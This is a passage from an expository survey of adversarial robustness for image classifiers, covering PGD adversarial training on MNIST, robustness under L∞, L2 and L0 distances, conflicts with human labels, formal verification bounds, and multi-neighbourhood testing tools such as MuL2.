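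Retraining can do harm if the labels are wrong. If a search has turned a 5 into a 6, adding the image to the training data as a 5 teaches the network to ignore the change that distinguishes the two digits. Fewer than half of the failures reported in the GIFTbench study were true failures, so a developer should have people check the labels before retraining.

### Training against an attacker

*Understanding Adversarial Training* (2015) reports that retraining on images with small pixel changes raised an MNIST network's test accuracy from 99.09% to 99.33%, and that the retrained network correctly read 80% of a collection of earlier failures. But new failures may appear after retraining, as happened when Nguyen and colleagues repeatedly retrained on fooling images.

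Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the search for new failures part of every training step. Their goal was to find weights θ that minimise the average of

max L(θ, *x* + δ, *y*), taken over all changes δ of at most 0.3 per pixel

where L measures how badly the network misjudges an image *x* with label *y*. The inner search, called projected gradient descent (PGD), starts from a random change within the limit. It moves every pixel by 0.01 in whichever direction increases the error, brings any pixel that has gone too far back to the limit, and repeats this 40 times. The network then trains on the result.

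Ordinary training gave this network 99.2% accuracy, but a one-step attack reduced it to 6.4%. After adversarial training, the results were:

| Images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 98.8% |
| One-step attack | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 random starts | 89.3% |
| The same 100-step attack, aimed at a retrained copy | 95.7% |

The strongest attack made the network misread 10.7% of images when aimed at the network itself, but only 4.3% when aimed at the copy. These errors include the 1.2% of images that the network misread unaltered. If the attack fooled the copy about as often as it fooled the network, most of the failures it caused were specific to one training run, unlike the weaknesses of ordinary networks, which are widely shared.

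The network also had to be large enough for adversarial training to work. When Mądry and colleagues trained a very small network against PGD attacks, it gave every image the same label, although it performed well with ordinary training.

### Robust by one measure, fragile by another

Schott and colleagues tested the network that Mądry and colleagues had trained, using many more attacks and three distance measures. They also built a recogniser, ABS, which has a separate variational autoencoder for each digit and chooses the digit whose autoencoder best explains the image. A variant, Binary ABS, first turns every pixel black or white. The table gives the median size of the smallest change that caused an error, followed by the accuracy when the size of the change was kept within a fixed limit.

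| Distance and limit | Ordinary network | Mądry's network | ABS | Binary ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞, 0.3 | 0.08; 0% | 0.34; 88% | 0.23; 8% | 0.44; 77% |
| L2, 1.5 | 1.1; 8% | 1.4; 35% | 2.3; 80% | 1.3; 39% |
| L0, 12 pixels | 9; 19% | 4; 0% | 22; 78% | 36; 82% |

Mądry's network was far more robust than the ordinary one under L∞, the distance used in its training. It was only slightly better under L2 and worse under L0, where changing four pixels was enough to make it misclassify half of the images.

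Accuracy measured at a single perturbation limit can favour a network trained with exactly that limit. Mądry's network, trained with an L∞ limit of 0.3, had higher accuracy than Binary ABS at that limit. But the median perturbation needed to fool Binary ABS was larger, and Binary ABS would have been well ahead at a limit of 0.35.

Much of the L∞ result may be due to how simple MNIST images are, since most of their pixels are nearly black or white. If a recogniser first rounds every pixel to 0 or 1, raising a pixel from 0.05 to 0.35 has no effect. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) reports that this rounding alone made an ordinary network about as robust as Mądry's. When the researchers also flipped five random pixels per image, both networks' accuracy fell below 50%.

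Raising the training limit is not a simple solution. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports that adversarial training of the same network failed with limits above 0.3. Even where a higher limit works, it can make the network ignore changes that matter to people.

### Ignoring changes that people see

Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated this problem with small changes that turn one digit into another. Besides the L∞ changes described earlier, they made L0 changes that altered about 26 pixels on average. At least 70% of people agreed on a new digit for 55 of those 100 images. The researchers then took the images that people read as a new digit and checked how often each network agreed:

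| Type of change | Ordinary network | Mądry's network |
|---|---|---|
| L0, about 26 pixels | 80% | 56% |
| L∞, 0.3 | 33% | 0% |
| L∞, 0.4 | 51% | 16% |

Only the middle row is within the limit that Mądry's network was trained for, and it is based on few images, since most of the automatic changes at 0.3 left the digit the same. But the ordinary network did better in every row. Tramèr and colleagues also trained networks with L∞ limits from 0 to 0.4. The higher the limit, the more robust the network was in the usual sense and the less often it agreed with people about the changed digits.

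The network with a mathematical guarantee at 0.4 also gave most of the automatically changed images their original label (96 of 100), but its labels matched people's on only 63%.

A network can ignore such changes and still score well on the test set because, as Tramèr and colleagues explain, MNIST is so clean and uniform that crude features predict the label. An 8 tends to have many bright pixels, for instance, and small changes barely affect that count. A network can rely on the count even though people don't. Rotating and shifting the training images made such shortcuts less reliable and brought the networks closer to human judgement, but those trained with large limits still did worse than the ordinary network.

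### Search and proof

A search that finds no failure may have used the wrong method. Mądry and colleagues' gradient-based tests suggested that a typical L2 change had to be larger than 5 before their network failed. Schott and colleagues tested the same network with an attack that needs no gradients and found that the median change needed was 1.4.

Formal verification tries to prove that no failure exists within a stated distance of an image. For an image *x* with label *y* and a limit ε, the quantity to find is

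*m* = min [z_y(*x*′) − zᵢ(*x*′)], taken over all images *x*′ within ε of *x* and all digits *i* ≠ *y*

Here z_y and zᵢ are the network's sums before the softmax. If *m* is above zero, every image in the neighbourhood gets the label *y*. A search approaches *m* from above, because each image it tries has a difference of at least *m*. A single negative difference proves that the network can fail. A verifier calculates a lower bound on *m*, and if that bound is positive, the network cannot fail in that neighbourhood.

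Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, note that finding *m* exactly is NP-hard, so the time needed can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Many verifiers therefore compute a cautious estimate instead. The simplest method tracks the range of values each neuron can take. For example, if a neuron subtracts a pixel value of 0.3 from one of 0.8, and each can change by up to 0.1, the result must be between 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 and 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. The verifier calculates these ranges layer by layer until it has ranges for the ten final sums.

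These ranges are often too wide because the method treats related values as independent. If two neurons copy the same pixel, their difference is always 0. But if the verifier tracks only that each is between 0.7 and 0.9, it allows a difference from −0.2 to 0.2. Over many layers, the excess can grow until the verifier can't prove anything, even if the network never fails.

*Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) reports an extreme case in which, for one MNIST network and an L∞ limit of 0.15, the fastest verifier proved none of the images safe, while two slower ones proved 84% safe. A verifier's inability to prove an image safe is therefore not evidence that the network fails within that limit. The slower verifiers took an average of about 2.4 and 5.3 hours per image. Running faster checks first and using the slowest only on unresolved images reduced the 5.3 hours to 2.8.

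Search and proof together can show how many images remain undecided. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) reports results for 300 MNIST images and a network trained to make proofs easier. The network misread 3 unchanged images and 39 more under a PGD attack of radius 0.2. The verifier proved 250 safe at that radius, leaving 8 (2.7%) undecided.

Training methods have improved too. Melis and colleagues train a network on both attacked images and worst-case ranges, because training on attacks alone produces networks that are hard to verify and training on ranges alone reduces ordinary accuracy. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) describes an MNIST network that is 98.4% accurate and provably keeps the correct label for more than 95% of the 10,000 test images when they are changed within a radius of 0.3. The proof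 also accounts for computer rounding errors, which many earlier proofs ignored. The radius in this type of proof is usually an L2 distance. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 gives an L2 distance of 8.4, so a guarantee for an L2 radius of 0.3 is much weaker than one for Mądry and colleagues' limit of 0.3 per pixel would be.

Even a perfect proof of robustness covers only the stated neighbourhood. An L∞ limit of 0.3 excludes a one-pixel shift of a white stroke, and most of the digits that DeepJanus or a generative model can draw also fall outside it. Search is still the practical way to look for errors on such images.

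### Testing many neighbourhoods at once

Testing around a single image shows little about the whole network. Downing and Bultan (2025), in *Black-Box Multi-Robustness Testing for Neural Networks*, sample around many images. Their tool, MuL2, adds random noise of a fixed L2 size to correctly classified images, returns out-of-range pixel values to the valid range, and records which of the resulting images the network misclassifies. It counts the failures and the types of failure, such as a 7 classified as a 1.

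In two-hour tests around the same 1,000 MNIST digits, with noise of size 4, MuL2 found 10,798 failures of 56 types for LeNet-1 and 554 failures of 16 types for the larger LeNet-5. These counts separate the two networks far more clearly than DeepJanus's frontier radius separated a good network from a poor one. However, MuL2 measures only resistance to random noise, and neither method predicts how a network will handle unfamiliar handwriting.

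MuL2 can also automatically discard a failure if the noisy image is within the chosen distance of two original digits with different labels, because its correct label is then uncertain. With noise of size 11, this check removed 279 of 15,573 reported failures for LeNet-1 and 342 of 12,098 for LeNet-5. Some of the remaining images may still be illegible, because random noise can make a digit unreadable without moving the image towards another digit, which it rarely does. Downing and Bultan did not ask people to label the images.

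### Which results hold for larger images

Adversarial training is also possible for colour photographs, but it did not reach the high accuracy seen on MNIST. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with a much smaller limit on pixel changes, 8 on the 0 to 255 scale, or about 0.03 on a 0 to 1 scale. Its accuracy was 87.3% on unaltered photographs and 45.8% under PGD. Attacks aimed at a retrained copy were again weaker, leaving accuracy at 64.2%.

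The same is true of ABS, Schott and colleagues' approach. A preliminary version reached only 54% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. Proofs have a similar limitation. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) finds that its method can guarantee only small L∞ distances on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and attributes this to theoretical limits.

Testing many neighbourhoods also works on larger images. MuL2 searched the neighbourhoods of 2,000 ImageNet photographs and found 1,310 failures of 132 types in one large network and 909 failures of 194 types in another.

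Tramèr and colleagues measured the conflict between robustness and human judgement only on MNIST, because no other image task had substantially robust networks to test. Sharif and colleagues' survey suggests that the same conflict could arise for photographs, since fairly small L∞ changes to CIFAR-10 images misled most people.

The tests of DeepMetis used digits and pictures of eyes from a graphics program, and those of DeepAtash used digits and film reviews. Neither tool was tested on photographs of everyday objects. Both need a description of the input that a program can edit, such as a digit's outline or the settings of the graphics program. Zohdinasab and colleagues propose using a generative model where no such description exists.
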